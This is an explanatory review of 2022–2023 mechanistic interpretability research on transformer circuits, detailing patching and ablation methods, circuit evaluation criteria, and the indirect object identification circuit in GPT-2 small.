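# Circuit studies of language models from 2022 and 2023: how much they explained, what they cost and whether they scale

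## What a circuit is and how a proposed circuit is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions are good, but nobody writes down the procedure the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers usually start with one narrow behaviour and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Those parts and the connections between them are called a circuit.

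A common example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which most readers would complete with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They looked for the parts of GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019, that make "Mary" more likely than "John" as the next word.

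### The transformer as a sum

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer holds a vector at every token position. The vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Since layers only add, information from an early layer stays available to all later ones unless, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

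Two kinds of component add to the residual stream: attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention head carries information from earlier token positions to the current one in two separable steps. First, it computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at the current position and each earlier one. The match between query and key determines how much weight each position gets, or how strongly the head "attends" to it. Then the head takes a "value" vector from each position, mixes these vectors by their weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current position's residual stream. An account of a head therefore has to cover both where it attends and what it copies. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and they are usually labelled by layer and head, counting from zero, so 9.6 means layer 9, head 6. An MLP is a feed-forward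 block that processes each position separately. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding them than in understanding heads.

After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a further function, the softmax, converts them to probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, rely on this for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. Leaving the initial embedding aside,

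logits = W_U × (1/RMS) × (sum of all 80 MLP outputs and all 5,120 head outputs),

where RMS, the root mean square, measures the size of the final residual stream. As long as one holds the RMS fixed, every component has its own additive share in the score of every token. The approximation is usually good, though it can fail for components in the last few layers, which contribute most of the final size.

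This structure lets researchers draw the model as a graph, in which the nodes are terms in the computation, such as a head's output, and the edges are the interactions between them. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Wang and colleagues treat each head at each token position as a node and leave all MLPs in place, so their circuit is a claim about attention heads only. Lieberum and colleagues also count MLPs as nodes, but note that single neurons or groups of neurons would probably be a better unit.

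### Measuring one component's influence

All of the tools require a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. The usual choice is the logit difference, logit("Mary") − logit("John"), which is the score of the right token minus the score of the wrong one. It ignores any component that raises both names equally, which is useful for studying how the model picks between them rather than how it comes to expect a name at all. It also suits the model's additive structure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that always takes 1 off the logit of a repeated name. That component contributes 1 to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model does. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. However, if the model was favouring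 the wrong name, an intervention that simply damages the model will lower that name's score, and the logit difference will rise as if the intervention had helped. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two scores separately.

Direct logit attribution is the method that requires the least compute. Researchers run the model once, store every component's output, and multiply each output by the unembedding matrix to get that component's share of the sum above. Lieberum and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions, then subtracted the mean over the four answer letters so that a component that favours all four equally scores zero. The method measures a component's direct effect, which is its influence on the output straight through the residual stream. A head that only changes where a later head attends may matter a great deal but have no direct effect.

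Activation patching detects that kind of influence. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, the intermediate outputs of its components. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's output with the saved one, lets everything downstream recompute, and checks whether the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for each component shows where the difference between the two landmarks matters. The change in the output is the component's total effect, through all routes combined. The method detects only components that handle something that differs between the prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so components that deal with English, or with locations in general, will not show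 up. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language.

Total effects do not show which components affect which others. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the influence of one "sender" head on a chosen "receiver", which can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream.

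1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a changed sentence, and store all activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its stored output, except the sender, which gets its output from the changed sentence. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original sentence a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it recomputed, and measure the change in logit difference.

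Freezing the other heads blocks any effect of the sender on the receiver that passes through a third head. The method still recomputes the MLPs, so what Wang and colleagues call a "direct" effect can include effects that pass through MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues use a narrower version. The receiver's input is a sum that includes the sender's output, so they subtract the sender's original output from it and add the sender's output on the other prompt, which leaves the MLPs in between unchanged.

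Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended path patching from single connections to any set of paths. Researchers list the paths they think matter, feed the original input along those and a different input along all the others, and measure how much the output changes. They call this localisation, meaning that it identifies which parts of the network matter for a behaviour but not what those parts compute. Wang and colleagues therefore followed each round of path patching with separate experiments on what the heads they had found attend to and what they write.

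### What to put in a component's place

To test a whole circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it, which they call ablation or knockout. There are three common ways to do this, and the result depends on which one they use.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the component's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes whatever varies across those sentences and keeps what they have in common.

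The reference sentences must therefore lack the information being tested. Suppose a head signals that a name has occurred twice. This is true of every IOI sentence, so the head's average output over IOI sentences still carries the signal. Replacing the head's output with that average would leave the model's performance unchanged, and the head would wrongly appear useless. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no name repeats and no answer is correct. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the information about grammar at each position. A circuit tested this way therefore still gets grammatical information from components outside it, which are not counted in its size.

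If the second prompt in a patching experiment uses different names from the first but repeats a name at the same position, the patch cannot reveal any component that tracks the position of the repeat, because that information is the same in both runs.

Resample ablation, the third form, replaces a component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research, argues for this method because the claim under test is usually that the component carries no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the model would be fine without it. A resampled output has all the usual properties of the component's output except its link to the current input. An average, however, may be a value that the component never produces. If a head writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other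 half, its mean is 0, and later components may respond to 0 unpredictably. Lieberum and colleagues resample from a question with a different correct letter, while Wang and colleagues use means for their knockouts, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break the behaviour, while denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore it. Roughly, noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric.

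They show this with two components, here X and Y, that feed a third, Z, which alone connects to the output. Patching one component at a time gives these results:

| How Z depends on X and Y | Noising breaks the behaviour at | Denoising restores the behaviour at |
|---|---|---|
| Z needs both (AND) | X, Y and Z | Z only |
| Z needs either one (OR) | Z only | X, Y and Z |

Restoring X has no effect in the AND case while Y is still corrupted, and corrupting X has no effect in the OR case while Y still works. Both arrangements occur in real transformers. A chain in which a later head depends on an earlier one behaves like AND, and a pair of redundant heads behaves like OR. Denoising a late component also exaggerates its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination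 into a high score for "Prize". Patching the clean value of that neuron into a corrupted run restores the answer by itself because the value already reflects the head's output, so a researcher who used only denoising would miss the head.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a finished circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M on the task, and F(C) is the same average with every node outside the circuit C knocked out.

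A circuit C is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the whole model M does, meaning |F(M) − F(C)| is small. It is complete if the two still perform similarly after any subset K of the circuit's nodes is removed from both, meaning |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K. It is minimal if, for every node v in C, there is some set K of other nodes in C such that removing v after K changes performance a lot, meaning |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

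Faithfulness alone is too weak, as Wang and colleagues show with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel and joined by an OR. Say that the model scores 4, that either sub-circuit alone also scores 4, and that with both gone the score is 0. A researcher who has found only C₁ will see perfect faithfulness, |4 − 4| = 0, having missed half of the mechanism. Removing parts from both circuit and model exposes the omission:

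| Proposed circuit | Parts K taken out of both | Score left in circuit | Score left in model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example also shows why the minimality test removes a set of nodes K before removing the node being tested. Removing one node v of C₁ from the circuit that contains both halves leaves the score at 4, because C₂ still works, so v looks superfluous. If C₂ is removed first, the score is still 4, but removing v then lowers it to 0, so v has a minimality score of 4. A node that does nothing would score 0 for every choice of K. A circuit can pass the test without being the smallest possible one, since C₁ alone would be just as faithful here.

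In practice, nobody can check completeness in full, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and more if each head is counted separately at each token position. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, then whole groups of heads with the same function, and then subsets found by a greedy search that adds nodes to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. A circuit can look complete under random sampling and fail under the greedy search, so a claim of completeness means little unless it states how the subsets were chosen.

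Another weakness of faithfulness is that it compares averages. A circuit that scores 6 on half of the sentences and 2 on the other half averages 4, the same as a model that scores 4 on every sentence, although the circuit is wrong by 2 each time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute difference on each input before averaging. They divide the result by the effect of replacing the whole input, and report one minus that ratio as the "proportion explained". Errors can also cancel between components. Some heads consistently lower the score of the right answer, and a circuit that omits these along with some of the helpful heads may match the full model by luck. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare the full output distributions of circuit and model, which penalises any deviation but also counts variation unrelated to the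 task.

Results on all three criteria depend on the test sentences. A circuit that meets the criteria on one set of templates may poorly describe what the model does with other text.

### Causal scrubbing and what researchers had explained by 2022

The three criteria test whether a researcher has the right parts. Causal scrubbing also tests whether those parts compute what the researcher thinks they do. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and matches its nodes to nodes of the model. For example, a researcher might propose that in a network that receives three numbers, component A computes whether the first exceeds 3, B whether the second does, and D whether either does. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, A's output on the second input can replace its output on the first without hurting the model's performance. The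 third number should not matter, so anything that depends only on it can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, makes every swap the explanation permits using randomly chosen replacements, and then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

The test is strict. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and recovered 84 to 88 per cent of performance with partial explanations and 72 per cent with the most specific one. A wrong explanation can still pass, because the test can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, and because leaving out components that work against the right answer can inflate the score. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later commented under the post that he still thought the metric was by far the most reasonable one available. He thought its main contribution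 was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability work a few months afterwards.

Before November 2022, the most detailed mechanisms known in language models came mostly from toy models. Elhage and colleagues had studied transformers of at most two layers with no MLPs, and found "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The mechanism is less simple than this description suggests. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the minimal version in a two-layer model, it explained 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect. Three studies applied circuit analysis to models trained for general use. Wang and colleagues published theirs, on the name task in GPT-2 small, in November 2022. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, followed in April 2023 and examined how the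 same model predicts a later year. In July 2023, Lieberum and colleagues published a study of how Chinchilla picks the letter of a correct answer.

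## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In the name task, the model must predict the indirect object, the person who receives something. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a short list of common words for places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token, so they fall at the same positions in every sentence from a given template. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so a model can't succeed by always picking the name in the same position.

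GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. In a sentence with exactly that difference, the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences, and its mean probability was 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent. The two results are compatible if accuracy means that the right name must score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, because the 99.3 per cent figure is based only on comparisons with the wrong name.

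A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in seven classes do roughly this. The circuit includes each head at only one token position, so it contains 1.1 per cent of all head-position pairs. In the workshop version of the paper, they counted 28 heads, also in seven classes. The number depends partly on where they set their cut-offs.

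| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repeat and where the first "John" was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | signals the repeat and where the first "John" was |
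| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | raises the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

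"Interpretability in the Wild" found these heads by working backwards from the output. It path-patched from every head to the logits, then looked for the heads that influence the ones it had found, and repeated this until it reached the early layers. The replacement activations came from the three-name version of each sentence, in which no name repeats. When the model runs, the heads act in the opposite order, from early layers to late, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written.

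### Detecting the repeat

In the first step, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend from "went", the token after the first "John", back to "John" and copy information about it. The residual stream at "went" then contains the information that "John" came just before. Wang and colleagues found these previous token heads by path patching into the keys of the induction heads at this position. They also gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most strongly to the preceding token, which suggests that they do the same thing outside the name task.

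At the second "John", two groups of heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", because their query at the second "John" matches information that the previous token heads wrote at "went". In ordinary text, an induction head would then raise the score of "went", but later heads in this circuit use its output differently. The induction head's attention depends on the position of the first "John", so its output can give later heads both the fact that the name is a repeat and the location of the earlier copy.

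Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" identified these four heads, and their attention patterns separated them into two pairs. On the repeated random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting that token.

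The evidence for the other three heads in these classes is weaker. The authors found 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 by patching into the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and call them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. Head 5.8 gives "went" more weight than any other token except the first in the text, but that weight is below 0.1. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random tokens, but on web text it attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence.

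Wang and colleagues did not have time to check in the model's weights that the duplicate token heads match identical tokens and copy position information. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, later examined how one of these heads, 3.0, communicates with the next class, the S-inhibition heads. They split each head's weights into 64 pieces, each writing along a single direction of the residual stream, and calculated how strongly each piece feeds a given later head. Two pieces of 3.0 fed the S-inhibition heads far more than the rest did. Adding or removing the signal along these two directions at one of the names changed which name the model avoided. This supports the claimed connection between the heads, though it doesn't show how 3.0 recognises a repeat.

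### Turning attention away from "John"

The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at "to", but the information about the repeat is still at the second "John". The four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject", the repeated name) move it to the "to" position. On average, they give 0.51 of their attention at "to" to the second "John". Their output there feeds into the queries of the name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by path patching into those queries. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

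*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives evidence that the S-inhibition heads are important. It describes a search for the smallest set of heads at the last token position that is sufficient for the task when researchers swap activations between prompts. Three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough to meet a threshold of 0.9. No single head in the model scored above 0.073, and no pair scored above 0.466.

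The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", wherever it stands, or to avoid a certain place in the sentence, whichever name stands there. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. In an ordinary sentence both lead to the same answer, so the authors built sentences in which they conflict:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name, but its first occurrence is now in the other place. This inverts only the position signal.
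- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both signals.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts only the token signal, because the repeated name again first occurs in second place.
- Using two unrelated names in the original order keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping those names as well inverts the position signal.

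The authors then ran the original sentence with the outputs of the S-inhibition heads taken from one of these variants, and let the rest of the model recompute. The logit difference, still measured for the original sentence, came out as follows:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

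Inverting the token signal alone halves the model's preference for "Mary". Inverting the position signal alone makes it prefer "John". The two effects roughly add up. If P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal, then

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T,

with a mean error of about 7 per cent of the baseline. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the token signal. A circuit that works like this mostly passes on a pointer to a place in the sentence, and much less the identity of the name.

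The same method shows where the pointer comes from. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads produced. Patching them from sentences with different names in the same places produced less than 8 per cent of that drop. These heads therefore supply the position signal but hardly any of the token signal, which presumably comes from the second "John" itself, where the S-inhibition heads attend.

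### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues did not work out what the position signal measures, and called this one of the most interesting directions for further work. They expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because a longer opening, which moves both occurrences by the same amount, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). This rules out absolute position, but many other signals would also be unaffected by a longer opening.

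Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features, which are often easier to interpret than whole heads. Kissane and colleagues removed the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three whose removal clearly lowered the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated name that earlier stood before or after the word "and". This suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and" in a phrase like "Mary and John".

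They tested this without the autoencoder, by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one experiment, the patched outputs came from sentences with different names and with extra text both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. That name stayed on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 per cent of its logit difference, where 0 per cent is the result of setting these outputs to zero. In the other experiment, they only changed "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43 per cent. The first result is hard to reconcile with a signal based on distance. The second counts against a general signal for "second name in the sentence", since "alongside" doesn't change the order of the names.

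Once the signal reaches "to", a single direction in the residual stream can represent it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for a direction between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that encodes whether to avoid the first or the second name. They patched only the value along that direction, taking the new value from the same sentence with the two names swapped. The model then chose the wrong name in 74.8 per cent of cases, compared with 54.8 per cent when they patched the whole residual stream at that point.

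Merullo and colleagues reached a similar result from the weights. One piece of head 8.10 feeds name mover 9.9 along a single direction. They set the head's output to a point on that line. Moving the point one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, whatever the names were. They also found a three-dimensional space they could use the same way to select items in longer lists. A record of which side of "and" a name was on would not be enough for a longer list, so the mechanism probably has other inputs in other kinds of text.

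### Copying the name

Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 produce the answer. Wang and colleagues found these heads first, because replacing their direct contribution to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference. At "to", their attention to "Mary" averages 0.59.

Two more tests checked whether these heads copy what they attend to. The first compared how much attention a head paid to a name with how much the head's output raised that name's score. Over 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81. The second tested copying separately from attention. It took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and converted the result to scores for every word. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For each of the three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring words in more than 95 per cent of 1,000 samples,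 compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The name movers will therefore copy almost any name they attend to, including a wrong one. Inverting both signals from the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, and the model then preferred "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The evidence for the name movers is the most complete of the seven classes, because the experiments cover the heads' attention, their output and what controls them.

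### The heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the right answer. They attend to names as the name movers do but lower the score of the name they attend to. Patching their direct contribution with activations from the three-name sentence raises the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign of the output reversed, these negative name movers scored 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head. The researchers speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

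McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that, in ordinary web text, head 10.7 mainly prevents the model from repeating words too readily. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression. They sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head affected most, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted this description.

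Their analysis of the weights covers both what the head writes and what it attends to. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when head 10.7 attends to a token, that token's own score is among the ten that fall most. The tokens it suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of" and "the". To test what the head attends to, they used the direction that stands for a predicted token as the query and compared it with a key for every token in the vocabulary. In 95.7 per cent of cases, the best match was the key for the predicted token.

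They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own score. By their measure, this reduced version preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predicted probabilities.

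That number is 82 per cent when measured by the average change in prediction error, but 45 per cent when measured by the size of the change on each individual prediction. The reduced head also keeps its original attention weights on the remaining tokens. Recomputing the attention from the model's current predictions alone recovered only 25 per cent, or 61 per cent after including related words and fitting two adjustments for each token. The evidence is therefore stronger for what 10.7 does to the tokens it attends to than for why it attends to them.

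The name task meets the conditions for copy suppression, because the name movers predict "Mary" and "Mary" is already in the sentence. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from the three-name sentences. The extra attention that the negative heads pay to "Mary" over the first "John" fell to 0.08 for 10.7 and to 0.0006 for 11.10. So the negative heads respond to what the name movers predict and don't need to detect the indirect object. A researcher who studied only the name task would see a head that makes the model worse, but on average the same head improves the model's predictions on web text.

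It is still unclear why such heads develop. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the hedging explanation. But McDougall and colleagues note that this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying, and they don't choose between the two explanations.

### The backup heads

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. To check whether they had missed any heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. They repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out and found other heads that now raised the score of "Mary". They selected the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

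In the undamaged model, these eight backup name movers behave differently from one another. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 favours the first "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and seems to track the subjects of clauses. The eight heads are grouped as "backup" because of what they have in common after the knockout, and they are less alike than the heads in the other classes.

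The negative heads also make up for part of the loss. After the knockout, head 11.10 lowers the right answer less than before, and 10.7 raises it slightly. Copy suppression explains most of this change. With the name movers gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the compensation to these two heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so their attention to "Mary" rises once the name movers are gone. They respond mostly to a signal other than the name movers' prediction of "Mary", and McDougall and colleagues could not identify that signal.

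Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused this redundancy. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which discourages reliance on any single part. It can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024) also found such compensation across several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

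Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether anything switches on at all when researchers remove a component. Instead of deleting an earlier component's signal, they vary its strength λ from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (its value on a prompt with the opposite answer). They then measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer at each strength. A component that waits for a failure would contribute the same amount until the signal became weak enough and only then change. They found that the contribution often follows a straight line,

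contribution = a + γ × λ,

where a and γ are fixed numbers for that component. If a is 0.4 and γ is −0.5, for instance, the component contributes −0.1 in normal operation and 0.4 when the signal is gone. Nothing about the component has changed, because it was offsetting the signal all along.

In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their method could reach followed such a line, all with a negative γ. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that half of the backup heads already act like name movers in the undamaged model. But the line does not describe the other three heads, and most of the evidence for it comes from other models doing a different task, judging whether statements are true.

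### What the authors left unexplained

The circuit contains no MLPs, although the model can't do the task without them. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out the first MLP made the model prefer the wrong name, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. Knocking out all the later MLPs together also made it prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1. The later MLPs must therefore do part of the task, with the computation spread so widely among them that removing one at a time does not reveal it.

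A plausible explanation for the first MLP's importance is that later layers use its output to identify each token, so removing it would leave the heads unable to distinguish one name from another. McDougall and colleagues treat this output as the model's effective encoding of each token. When they deleted the original embedding just after this MLP, the model's average prediction error on web text fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

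The later MLPs are harder to study, and Makelov and colleagues show how a search for their role can mislead. They looked for a direction inside the layer 8 MLP that carries the position signal. Patching along the direction they found lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, though patching the entire MLP did not lower it at all. The direction combined two unrelated parts, one that varies with the order of the names but has no effect on the MLP's output, and another that could change the answer but barely varies in normal use. Patching along the combination used the variation in the first part to push the second to unusual values, which created a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. When they excluded the first part, the effect dropped to 13.5 per cent.

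Wang and colleagues also did not analyze the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. They could not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Path patching found several heads that affect this attention through the keys but none with a significant effect through the queries, so it is unknown what produces the queries at "to" that match a repeated name. In Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a discussion with three of the authors, Alexandre Variengien lists the role of the MLPs and the encoding of position among the remaining hard problems. Kissane and colleagues have since identified what the position signal refers to, but they did not explain how the heads in layers 5 and 6 compute it.

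## How much of the name task the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by mean-ablating every attention head outside it. Heads in the circuit kept their real output only at the token position where the circuit includes them. The mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the remaining scores. The gap was small for ten random subsets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a greedy search found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's original score of 3.56.

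These results are compatible because they describe different experiments. The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the score when all 26 heads are present, while the gap of 3.09 appears only after removing heads that the search picked to make the circuit and model disagree. Suppose that removing them leaves a score of 0.2 in the circuit and 3.29 in the model. The model would then have another way to find the right name that the circuit omits, but this would not show while all the heads were working. The circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own definition, which requires a small gap for every subset. Most of the subsets that the search found mix heads from several classes and have no obvious interpretation, so it is unclear what the circuit leaves out.

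The minimality results were better. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads they could remove first, so that removing the head itself then changed the score by at least 1 per cent of 3.56. For most heads, this set was the rest of the head's class. However, 1 per cent is a low threshold, and the backup name movers had the smallest effects.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler, 13-head circuit for comparison. It consists of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Its score differs from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The match is slightly closer probably because leaving out both the negative name movers and the backup heads produces errors that cancel. The smaller circuit does worse on completeness, which measures how well a circuit still matches the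 model when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads exposes large gaps between the smaller circuit and the model, while the 26-head circuit passes both tests. When a greedy search chooses which heads to remove, the two circuits have similarly large gaps.

### Averages and single sentences

The 87 per cent figure comes from comparing two averages. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, objected that such a comparison can hide errors on individual sentences. The programme chairs asked the authors to discuss the study's limitations more critically and to avoid overstating its claims.

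The logit difference varies a lot between sentences in this task, with a standard deviation of about 40 per cent. The authors had no good explanation for this, but thought the model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates. One of them later suggested that components outside the circuit may adjust the prediction based on meaning. For example, the recipient of a bone could plausibly be a dog, while a kiss makes a person's name more likely. The same author accepted that the circuit is incomplete in the sense that it doesn't explain the full spread of the model's outputs.

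One argument for still using the mean is that some of the variation between sentences may be noise, and even an untrained network produces noise that has no interesting explanation. Researchers who want to know why a model performs well can reasonably ignore that noise. The argument is weaker if they want to know why the model sometimes fails, because an explanation of its average success may not explain the failures.

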